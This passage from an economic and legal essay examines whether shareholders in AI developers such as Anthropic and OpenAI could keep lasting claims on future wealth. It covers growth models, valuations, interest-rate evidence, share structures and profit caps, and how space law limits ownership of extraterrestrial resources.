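Such growth might become possible if AI systems took over the research that improves AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) traces this idea to I. J. Good, who wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, applied it to economic power in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). In Christiano's simple model, relative sizes stay constant because everyone grows at the same rate. If growth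 instead speeds up as an economy gets larger, the largest economy pulls further ahead without attacking or robbing anyone.

A simple equation shows how abruptly this could happen. Let the growth rate be proportional to size, so that dY/dt = kY². Then

Y(t) = 1 ÷ (1/Y₀ − kt).

If k is 0.03, a follower that starts at size 1 initially grows 3% a year. A leader that starts at size 1.1 is 1.6 times as large as the follower after 25 years and 11 times as large after 30. The two economies would look similar for most of that period, so the closeness of today's race is weak evidence against a runaway winner.

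A company would find this much harder than a country. One that began with 0.1% of world output and doubled every year, while everyone else grew 10% a year, would produce half of world output within twelve years. Meanwhile, it would have to buy chips, electricity and land from people who could see it becoming dominant and could raise their prices or refuse to sell. It would also have to keep its discoveries to itself. Developers have not managed that so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model within the past few years.

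### Chips, land, customers and later firms

Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which AI developers have enormous revenues but thin profit margins. World output grows 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045. The four leading developers have automated about 6% of the economy, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profit margins to about 1%, similar to those of American grocery stores, so each earns $100 billion a year in profit. Each developer's profit is then a smaller share of world output than Google's is today.

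This scenario is pessimistic for the developers by historical standards. Output in 2045 is $562 trillion higher than now. If AI caused all of that growth, the four companies would together keep 0.07% of the gain, about a thirtieth of the fraction Nordhaus found for innovators in general. Goldstein and Salib present the scenario as one plausible outcome among many. Their arguments about imitation do not determine the profit margin, but they do show that revenue is a poor guide to what shareholders would earn.

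Gains that AI developers don't keep could go to other companies instead of customers. ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, TSMC makes the chips, and Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. Goldstein and Salib consider these markets considerably more concentrated than the market for models, though AMD, Intel and Google are competing with Nvidia. Goldstein and Salib don't predict who will win. Profits for chip makers would fit the model of Growiec and colleagues, in which hardware becomes the bottleneck.

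Later, the scarce inputs might be land and raw materials. Chow and colleagues point out that these inputs could soar in value if AI can replace labour but not them. That depends on how production works in an automated economy, which is highly uncertain.

Companies that do not exist yet might gain more than any of these. Trammell and Patel expect the fastest growth among startups built around AI from the beginning, including some not yet founded. Private firms hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000, and Trammell and Patel expect the share to keep rising. A company whose value lies in secret technology is hard for outsiders to judge, so it can sell shares at a better price to a few large investors who can examine it closely.

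### What the valuations imply

World household wealth is very roughly $500 trillion, so Anthropic's valuation of $380 billion in February 2026 was about 0.08% of it. The worked illustration assumes 5%, which would require a company worth $25 trillion, about 66 times Anthropic's valuation. If the share is 0.08% and every other assumption stays the same, an investor who starts with 1% of the company ends up with around 76,000 galaxies instead of 5 million.

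But a valuation is an average over possible futures, so the price alone doesn't show whether investors expect steady success or a small chance of dominance. Investors who cared only about the average would pay about the same for a company certain to keep 0.08% of world wealth as for one with a 1% chance of getting 8% and a 99% chance of failing.

The table shows how little investors have to believe. It values a developer with $10 trillion of revenue, as in Goldstein and Salib's scenario, at 20 times its yearly profit. It assumes that the ratio of world wealth to output stays the same, which would put world wealth at about $3,000 trillion in 2045.

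| Profit margin | Yearly profit | Value of the company | Fraction of world wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.1 trillion | $2 trillion | 0.07% |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $20 trillion | 0.7% |
| 30% | $3 trillion | $60 trillion | 2% |

If the company earned a grocer's profit margin, it would be worth about the same fraction of world wealth in 2045 as Anthropic was in February 2026. An investor could have paid Anthropic's February 2026 price without expecting a lasting monopoly. Even at a 30% margin, which would require most of the arguments about imitation to be wrong, the company would be worth less than 5% of world wealth.

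The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, lost about a third of its value in 2022. A similar fall in AI shares would be painful for their holders, but ordinary market swings like this are small compared with the factor of 66 between Anthropic's valuation and the illustration.

### Evidence from interest rates

Share prices mix several things together: how much AI will achieve, which company will profit and how investors value money in the future. Chow and colleagues proposed looking instead at real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. Someone who expects to be much richer in twenty years has less reason to save today. Someone who expects to be dead has less reason still. Either way, borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings. In a simple textbook version,

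r = ρ + δ + g/σ.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption. σ measures how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time. If σ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2% to 10%, the interest rate rises by eight percentage points. An extinction risk of 1% a year adds one point.

Chow and colleagues tested the link using growth forecasts and interest rates from many countries, including yields on inflation-linked bonds. On average, a one-percentage-point rise in expected growth went with a rise of about half a point in real rates, but changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the changes in rates. At the end of 2022, the ten-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%, which on a simple reading of their data implied growth of 2.6% a year. They define transformative AI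 that goes well as AI that raises growth above 30% a year.

In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was probably more than 30 years away or markets were badly wrong. In an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Other forces also move these rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite a Federal Reserve governor who argued that tariffs and other fiscal policy were pushing the underlying rate down strongly.

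*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) avoids part of this problem by looking at how interest rates change when news about AI arrives. It examines US government bond yields around 30 releases of major models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls clustered around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

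Chow and colleagues would predict the opposite if investors took the releases as news of faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, in the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth, by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be an odd effect of better AI.

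Two of the other explanations they discuss concern who captures the gains. If AI shifts wealth towards people who own shares, the more cautious households who set the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer and so save more, even though the economy is growing faster. Or the gains may go to rich people who save most of what they get and put some of it into safe assets. In both cases, yields fall because the benefits of AI go to owners. A third explanation, unrelated to ownership, is that AI might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

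Björkegren (2026), which Andrews and Farboodi cite, also found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. This would be expected if investors thought that closed models enrich their owners and open models enrich everybody. The evidence is only suggestive, because Andrews and Farboodi's own data do not show which explanation is right, and a few dozen releases over three years is a small sample.

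In theory, the same pattern could occur on a much larger scale. The economist Caleb Maresca built a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets drops to nearly zero. The extra return that investors get for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Wachter and Wachter found that large technology firms' spending on AI implies expected long-term growth of about 7%, which adds only about half a percentage point to the safe interest rate in their model. Low interest rates therefore no longer look like strong evidence that investors dismiss transformative AI.

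Investors who believed the claim about lasting ownership would have a reason to act on it early. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) considers a world in which each household's wealth when the technology is invented determines how much AI labour it will control. Households therefore compete to accumulate wealth before then, which raises interest rates before the technology exists. The fall in yields around model releases shows no sign of this competition, though other effects could be hiding it.

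### How AI could lower or raise share prices

Faster growth can make the average share cheaper. Suppose that a company pays a dividend D that grows with the economy for ever. Its price is

P = D ÷ (r − g).

Growth raises future dividends, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. Substituting the formula for r, without extinction risk, gives

r − g = ρ + g(1/σ − 1).

If σ is below 1, this gap widens as growth speeds up, and the price falls. With impatience of 2% and a σ of 0.5, shares sell for 25 times their dividends when growth is 2% and for about 8 times when growth is 10%. At a σ of 1 the two effects cancel, and above 1 the price rises. Economists disagree about σ. Chow and colleagues cite one estimate as low as 0.1, based on British mortgage borrowers.

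A fall of this kind wouldn't make AI shareholders less important, because their dividends would be growing as fast as the economy, and Trammell and Patel point out that dividends are what count for the distribution of income. But the possibility of such a fall makes a weak stock market poor evidence against transformative AI.

High AI share prices are also poor evidence of future profits because people who fear losing their jobs to AI might buy the shares as insurance. They would accept a low average return because the shares would pay most when they needed the money. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models this. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from an outline by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve.

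Each year in the model brings a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI. Total consumption then jumps by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household is left with 25% less. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by a fifth. Because the household is poorer, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to it as before. The more likely the leap, the more it will pay for AI shares:

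| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

With a 1% chance, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares for each dollar of dividends. Part of that difference reflects fear of losing income, so attributing all of it to expected profits would overstate the share of the gains that investors expect AI companies to capture.

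The insurance is incomplete because households cannot buy every asset that will gain value. Founders and early investors hold much of the valuable stock, and some of the companies do not exist yet. If households could buy these stakes, most of the premium on AI shares would disappear. Chen's model is consistent with the high prices of AI shares in recent years, but ordinary optimism about profits could also explain them, and the model includes no test to distinguish the two explanations.

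### Outcomes that prices leave out

Share prices also omit some of the outcomes that matter most to the claim. In standard theory, the price of an asset is the average, over all possible futures, of what it pays multiplied by how much investors would value extra money in that future:

price = E[M × Y].

Y is the payment, and M is the value of an extra dollar at that time compared with a dollar today. Andrews and Farboodi point out that M could be zero, either because everyone is dead or because AI has made everything so plentiful that more money is useless. A future with an M of zero adds nothing to the price, however large Y is.

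The chance of extinction or unlimited plenty does not affect the relative price of two assets that pay out at the same date. Suppose investors come to see a 30% chance that humanity dies out within 20 years. Every payment due in 20 years would lose 30% of its value, whether it came from an AI developer or a supermarket, so the ratio between the two prices would not change. We therefore cannot infer the chance of either future from a high price for AI shares relative to others. The yield on a safe 20-year bond would rise by about 1.8 percentage points, but hope of unlimited plenty would also raise it.

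A long delay has a similar effect even if people survive and still want money. At a real interest rate of 3%, a promise to pay $110 trillion, the world's whole present annual output, in 1,000 years would sell today for about $16. Settling the galaxies in the worked illustration would take far longer than that. Even a buyer who was certain that a share would eventually bring in all five million galaxies would have almost no reason to pay more for it now, unless they could sell the title to those galaxies much sooner.

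## What AI companies' documents give their shareholders

A share that pays off mainly in the distant future is worth buying today if its owner can collect money from it before then or sell it. Company law and the company's charter, which defines each class of shares, determine how far an owner can do either. Delaware law governs both OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic.

### What a share entitles its holder to

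Shareholders receive dividends only when the board declares them. Courts hardly ever force a board to pay, so a very profitable company can keep its profits for decades. Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, and its parent company, Alphabet, declared its first dividend in 2024. Shareholders who wanted money before then had to sell their shares, and buyers paid for them because they expected future dividends or a higher resale price.

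If their class of share has votes, shareholders also elect directors and approve mergers and changes to the charter. When a company winds up, they divide whatever remains after it has paid its debts, which could include compensation to people it has harmed. Anthropic has warned investors that it could not insure itself against the damages from a "catastrophic AI-related incident", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Shareholders could lose their whole investment to such claims, but they would owe nothing more.

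The most common threat to a holder's fraction is dilution. If a company with N shares issues n more to other people, then

new fraction = old fraction × N ÷ (N + n).

Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* takes its figures on Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public, from the final prospectus of 18 November 2026. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares to the public and 313 million to other companies, all at $83, which left 13.22 billion shares outstanding. If all stock options and other commitments turned into stock, the total would rise to 18.14 billion, and a 1% stake in the outstanding shares would shrink to 0.73%.

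A stake can rise in value even as it shrinks as a fraction of the company. For example, an investor might have held 1% of Anthropic, counting all promised shares, just before it raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. Ignoring new grants to staff, the May round cut the stake to 0.93% and the November sales cut it to 0.87%. Over those six months, the stake's value rose from $9 billion to about $13 billion.

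At the IPO price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 0.3% of world household wealth. To reach the 5% assumed in the worked illustration, its share of that wealth would have to grow about 17-fold, compared with 66-fold from its February valuation. It would probably need much more capital along the way. Bercea puts Anthropic's spending commitments, mainly for computing power, at about $900 billion. If Anthropic paid for all of this by selling new shares at $83, present holders' fraction of the company would shrink by 37%. Revenue should cover much of the spending, since by October sales were running at about $81 billion a year.

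A merger can end the claim. In Delaware, the board and the holders of a majority of the votes can usually approve a sale of the whole company for cash. Shareholders who voted against it must take the price or ask a court to set a fair one, and either way they get no share of later profits. A majority can usually amend the charter too, though a class of shares gets its own vote if an amendment would harm its particular rights. Delaware's legislature can also change the statute, and the new version binds existing companies.

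OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes Anthropic's warning that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for this reason.

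This duty legally protects directors who turn down profit. It doesn't entitle the public to any of the money, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for striking the wrong balance. The board decides how much shareholders lose, whereas OpenAI's profit cap set a figure in advance.

### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. It said at the time that it capped each investor's and employee's returns at a level agreed in advance. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected the multiple to be lower for later investors. Any return above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and employees.

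Investors signed an agreement that OpenAI's mission came first, even if they lost their entire stake. Only directors without a financial interest could vote on payouts. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another developer to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors got nothing.

The table shows what a $10 million first-round investment would be worth as the company grew, ignoring dilution.

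| Growth in OpenAI's value | Investor without a cap | Investor with a cap of 100 times | Nonprofit's gain from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | $500 million | $500 million | $0 |
| 100-fold | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| 1,000-fold | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| 10,000-fold | $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion |

If new shares halved the investor's fraction of the company, the uncapped stake in the last row would fall to $50 billion. The capped investor would still get $1 billion, because the cap would take effect at 200-fold growth instead of 100-fold. Above that point, the capped investor's payout stays the same however much the company grows.

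Even so, the cap would not have ended the investor's claim on long-run resources, because it limited what OpenAI paid out and the investor could reinvest that money anywhere. If owners divided the affectable universe in proportion to wealth, as in the worked illustration, $500 trillion of household wealth and 20 billion galaxies would mean one galaxy for every $25,000. The capped investor's $1 billion would then correspond to 40,000 galaxies, and the uncapped investor's $100 billion to 4 million. Both galaxy counts would be lower if the rest of the world grew richer before the payout, which it presumably would if OpenAI had grown 10,000-fold.

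The caps changed long before any investor could have earned such sums. In 2021, Altman said that the cap was in "single digits", apparently for new investors. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 250 times in 2030 and 10,000 times around 2050. The cap would eventually stop limiting any stake that grew more slowly than 20% a year, but a stake that grew faster could still reach it, for example at the 30% a year that Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well.

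In May 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would drop the caps and give everyone ordinary stock. He wrote that capped profits had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." He was arguing that the public no longer needed protection from a single winner. The caps could still have mattered to investors, who had reportedly pressed for their removal.

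The first-round cap could limit investors' returns well before OpenAI became dominant. Suppose that OpenAI was worth $3 billion when those investors bought in. By late March 2026 its valuation was $852 billion, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026), or 284 times as much. Even if dilution had halved their fraction, the first investors would have made 142 times their money without the cap, while OpenAI's valuation was still less than 0.2% of world household wealth.

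OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the deal closed the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also appoints every director of the business arm and can replace them at any time, so the other shareholders have no say over who sits on the board.

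The percentages have probably fallen since. If the investors who put in $110 billion in February 2026 bought at the March valuation, and the Foundation bought nothing, its stake fell from 26% to about 23%.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares at a set price. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year until 2040. Selling new shares adds money to OpenAI's valuation but doesn't in itself raise the share price, so if OpenAI kept issuing stock, its valuation would have to rise well above ten times the original $500 billion.

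Above the trigger, the Foundation receives more equity the further the price has risen. OpenAI does not give the number of shares in its description, but the arithmetic of an ordinary warrant sets a limit. If the warrant covers W shares at a set price K and the market price is P, the holder can give up some of the shares to pay for the rest and keep

W × (1 − K ÷ P).

A warrant over 10% of the company would therefore be worth 5% of the company if the share price were twice the set price, 9% if it were ten times the set price, and never more than 10%. Under the 2019 terms, the nonprofit's share would have kept rising towards 100% as OpenAI grew. Under the new terms, the other shareholders would get most of the value from an extreme success unless the warrant is very large. If the explosive growth came only after 2040, the warrant would add nothing, and the Foundation would have only its ordinary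 shares.

The nonprofit's right to the excess was the part of OpenAI's documents that dealt most directly with the possibility that one company would capture much of the world's wealth. OpenAI replaced it after six and a half years, before that could happen. Ordinary shareholders are better placed to resist such a change, because they can sue and may have a class vote, but a claim on galaxies would have to survive every such renegotiation for millions of years.

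### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic separates the right to money from control of the company, and it has never capped its shareholders' profits. The October 2026 filing describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Held by | Right to money | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
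| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company that belongs to seven co-founders | None | 50.1% on general matters |
| E | Employees other than those co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors the trust does not choose. The seven founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, so any four of them can settle the outcome, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

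Each founder held between 241 and 245 million Class A shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is about 1.8% of the shares outstanding after the IPO, or nearly 13% for all seven founders together. Issuing new stock will reduce these percentages, but thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that the founders' share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many Class A shares the company issues. The founders can also give away most of their stock, as they have pledged to do, and keep control.

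The founders' control depends on their staying. If fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. Anthropic then cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This slows any attempt to take over the board.

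The trust's power has no such end date, but others may be able to change it. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement. The required majority would grow over time, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). On one reading of the charter before the IPO, which the online post *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* presents as surprising, the trust's stock would exist forever unless the trust chose to convert it, and Anthropic could not strip the trust of its powers in the meantime. Thezvi reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

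KSL reports that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Class T stock. Nothing in the structure lets Class A holders choose a majority of the board while the trust keeps its present role, even after the founders' share disappears.

Somebody who hopes to keep a Class A share for centuries has a right to money that has no end date and that heirs can inherit. But the board decides when to pay, and most of its members answer to trustees who gain nothing from a dividend. Anthropic has warned that its structure may lead to decisions against shareholders' "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

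For now, Anthropic has a strong reason to treat shareholders well, because it will probably want to sell more shares. That incentive would weaken if the company became so rich that it no longer needed outside money, as it does in the galaxy forecasts. The board could then keep spending the profits on the company's public purpose, and Class A holders could do little except sell their shares.

The structure also makes it hard for a hostile buyer to force founders to accept cash for their shares, since a merger needs the approval of the board and a majority of votes. This protects other Class A holders from a hostile buyer too, but not from a sale that the founders and the board want.

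### Votes and money at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta also give their founders more votes than money. Both have a class of stock with ten votes a share, held mostly by founders, and sell one-vote shares to the public. Alphabet also has a class with no votes. In a company with only one-vote and ten-vote shares, a founder who owns a fraction x of the stock, all of it with ten votes, has

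fraction of votes = 10x ÷ (1 + 9x).

Holding half the votes therefore requires owning one eleventh of the stock, or 9.1%. A founder who sells or gives away too much stock loses control. Anthropic's Class F stock removes this risk, because its 50.1% of the votes would remain even if the founders owned no other stock.

SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's stock-market listing in June 2026 concentrated power with its chief executive, Elon Musk, whereas at Anthropic four founders have to agree.

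Extra votes for founders do not directly reduce anyone's dividend, but they may reduce returns because shareholders cannot remove managers who waste money. The investor paper *Misalignment Under the Radar* (2024) cites evidence that institutions invest less in companies with two classes of stock. An earlier analysis by the same authors found that companies which combined two classes with staggered terms for directors did worse than the stock market. That result does not apply directly to Anthropic, which plans to introduce staggered terms only after the founders' share has gone. An average over ordinary companies also cannot settle what would happen to one that automated much of the economy.

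Someone who wants a stake in Google DeepMind or xAI has to buy shares in the parent company, which also has other businesses. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising, and xAI's parent, SpaceX, launches rockets and operates satellites. The parent's board can spend profits from AI on those other businesses or use the other businesses' profits to pay for AI.

Investors can also own part of an AI company through shares in another company. Amazon holds non-voting stock equal to 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding shares, so an investor with 1% of Amazon has an indirect interest in 0.146% of Anthropic. Anthropic's profits would reach that investor only if Anthropic's board paid Amazon a dividend and Amazon's board then passed the money on. But Amazon has many other sources of income, so if Anthropic failed, Amazon's shareholders would lose a much smaller share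 of their investment than Anthropic's direct shareholders would.

### Who can buy the shares

Until 2026, most people could not buy shares in a company that was mainly an AI developer. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel gave the example of xAI, which the sultan of Oman could invest in but an American could not buy directly through a workplace retirement account. They saw this as part of a longer trend in which private firms' share of American non-financial corporate capital has risen from 8% to 19%.

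People who can't invest in private companies directly can get some exposure to them through public companies that do, as Microsoft did with OpenAI. Banks also lend small depositors' savings to private firms, though the depositors receive only interest. Companies go public to reach more investors, so Trammell and Patel expect that few would do so if a handful of people held nearly all the wealth.

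However, SpaceX, which includes xAI, went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, and Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI had also planned to go public in 2026, but Altman said it had delayed the sale to deal with safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Trammell and Patel's own reasoning may explain the listings. A company that has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing has much to gain from a larger pool of investors, at least while the public still has a lot of money to invest.

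Small investors got little of Anthropic at the offer price of $83 a share. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares to the public, 7.4% of those outstanding. Less than a fifth of the shares sold went to individuals, so they got at most about 1.5% of the company. The shares first traded on the open market at $111.50, and anyone with a brokerage account can now buy them at the market price. But Anthropic's valuation had already risen from $380 billion in February to $1.5 trillion at the IPO, and only private investors and staff could share in that rise.

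Being allowed to buy shares also matters little to people without savings. Trammell and Patel give the distribution of publicly traded stock among American households in 2023. The last column compares each group's average holding with the average for all households.

| Households by wealth | Share of all stock | Average holding, relative to the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 times |
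| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 times |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 0.02 times |

An average household in the richest 1% owns 2,700 times as much stock as an average household in the poorest half. Even if everyone within each group held the same amount, the Gini coefficient would be 0.9, and Trammell and Patel think the true figure is well above that. Ownership of private companies is even more concentrated.

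A small holding would still be an enormous claim if the galaxy forecasts were right. At $25,000 a galaxy, twelve Anthropic shares bought for about $1,000 correspond to one twenty-fifth of a galaxy, or around 2 billion stars, while someone with no capital would get none. On these assumptions, how people lived would depend far more on whether they owned anything than on how much they owned, though a founder would have much more power than a small investor.

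### Claims on money and claims on territory

OpenAI's account of its structure and Anthropic's description of its share classes deal with money and votes. Neither assigns shareholders any territory or resources in space. If Anthropic bought a mine on an asteroid, the mine would belong to the company rather than its shareholders, just as an airline's engines belong to the airline.

SpaceX is better placed than the other developers to reach such resources, but its charter could not create title to them either. A charter binds the company, its directors and its shareholders. If SpaceX promised every shareholder a plot on Mars, the shareholders could hold SpaceX to the promise, but it would not bind a rival company that landed on one of those plots. To make the rival leave, a shareholder would need a government that recognised the title and could enforce it on Mars.

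## What space law allows a company to own

A government that gave a company title to part of Mars would probably break the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the basis for almost all other space law. More than 110 states have joined the treaty, including the United States, China and Russia. So wealth alone does not meet the fourth condition for a lasting claim, which is that law or force turns money into title over new resources.

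### The ban on national appropriation

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty lets every state freely explore and use outer space, with free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Article II bars "national appropriation" of any of it by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or "any other means". A country could therefore run a base on Mars for a century without gaining any territory.

Article II mentions only national appropriation, and the lawyer Stephen Gorove argued in 1969 that it did not prohibit individuals from appropriating parts of space. The usual reply is that appropriation by a company is also national, because Article VI counts companies' activities in space among the "national activities" for which states are responsible. The appropriate state must authorise and continually supervise those activities.

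That reply is incomplete, because a state can be responsible for what a company does without owning what the company takes. A better argument is that title to land has value because a court will order other people off it. If an American court ordered a Chinese company off a Martian plain because an American company owned it, the United States would be governing that plain, which Article II forbids no matter who the owner is. Most space lawyers conclude that Article II also rules out private title to places.

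Gregory Nemitz, an American, registered a claim to the asteroid Eros in 2000 and billed NASA $20 for parking after it landed a probe there the next year. A federal court in Nevada dismissed his lawsuit in 2004 because neither the treaty nor anything else he cited gave him property rights in an asteroid. So even if Gorove was right that the treaty does not forbid private title, a company would still need some law that creates it.

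### Owning material without owning the place

Governments have treated material from space much like fish caught on the high seas, which belong to the crew that catches them even though the crew owns no part of the sea. American astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, and other states accepted that it belonged to the United States. Three specks of Moon rock from a Soviet probe sold at auction in New York in 1993 for $442,500. But the amounts were tiny and nearly all of the material went to scientists, so these cases are weak precedents for industrial mining.

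In 2015 the United States gave companies the right to own resources they recover in space. Under section 51303 of the United States Code, *Asteroid resource and space resource rights*, an American citizen who commercially recovers a space resource may "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" it. Citizens include companies organised under American law, such as a Delaware company. The right covers only resources the company has "obtained", and it is subject to the international obligations of the United States. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over, or ownership of, any celestial body by passing the law.

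The Space Review argues that the law still leaves the ownership of some space resources unclear. One difficulty is what counts as "obtained". A company that has drilled a core of ice has clearly obtained it, but one that has only mapped the ice or fenced it off probably has not, so a rival could later take the same deposit.

Luxembourg followed in July 2017 with a law under which space resources can be owned. A company needs government authorisation for each mission and a registered office in Luxembourg, but its shareholders can live anywhere. The United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed their own laws. An AI developer that disliked one country's terms could set up a subsidiary in another.

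No national law binds other countries. To gain wider acceptance, the United States and seven partners launched the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and other bodies, in October 2020. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. They also agree to use safety zones, which are areas around an operation where another party's activity could cause harmful interference. A state that sets up a safety zone should announce it, make it no larger than the operation requires and end it when the operation ends. The state must also respect the right of free access, so a safety zone is closer to a temporary warning area than to property.

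Vietnam became the 78th country to sign the Artemis Accords on 28 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). A month earlier, NASA said that nearly two thirds of the Outer Space Treaty's signatories had joined. China and Russia have not signed. The Accords cover only governments' civil activities, not the commercial sector (SpacePolicyOnline, *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70*). They help a mining company mainly by making it awkward for 78 governments to argue later that all extraction is illegal.

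The Moon Agreement of 1979, by contrast, makes the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". It also covers the rest of the solar system except Earth. No state, company or person can own the surface or resources still in place. Once mining becomes feasible, the parties must set up an international system to manage it and share the benefits fairly. Fewer than twenty states belong, and none of them can launch people into space. Saudi Arabia left in 2024. Some states, including Australia and Mexico, have joined both the Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords.

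The Agreement somewhat supports Gorove's reading of the older treaty. Its drafters explicitly listed companies and individuals, which they would have had less reason to do if Article II already covered them. But drafters often repeat a rule to remove doubt.

### The United Nations talks

A working group of the UN's space committee has been trying since 2022 to write principles that all sides can accept. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, by the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, divides the July 2025 text into two parts. The first contains provisions on which delegations broadly agree, though many disputed words are in brackets. This part lets every state conduct space resource activities, provided they do not amount to national appropriation.

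The second part contains the provisions on which delegations had not reached a common understanding, including most of what a mining company would want to know. Delegations had not agreed whether extraction is compatible with Article II, whether states may declare temporary safety zones, or whether miners must avoid exhausting a site or destroying a celestial body. Rules for transferring ownership of resources are mentioned only in a bracketed phrase on a list of possible later work. The clause on extraction was still unsettled in the October draft, to which Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) responded.

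Freeland reported on the group's progress in April 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. He and Ahmed were to circulate a consolidated draft by early September. The group planned up to six further meetings, starting on 24 September, and hoped for consensus by 2027. Under the work plan in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the full committee would then have to agree, and the General Assembly might adopt the principles as a resolution. Any committee member could block consensus, and the resolution would not be legally binding.

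### Taking an asteroid apart

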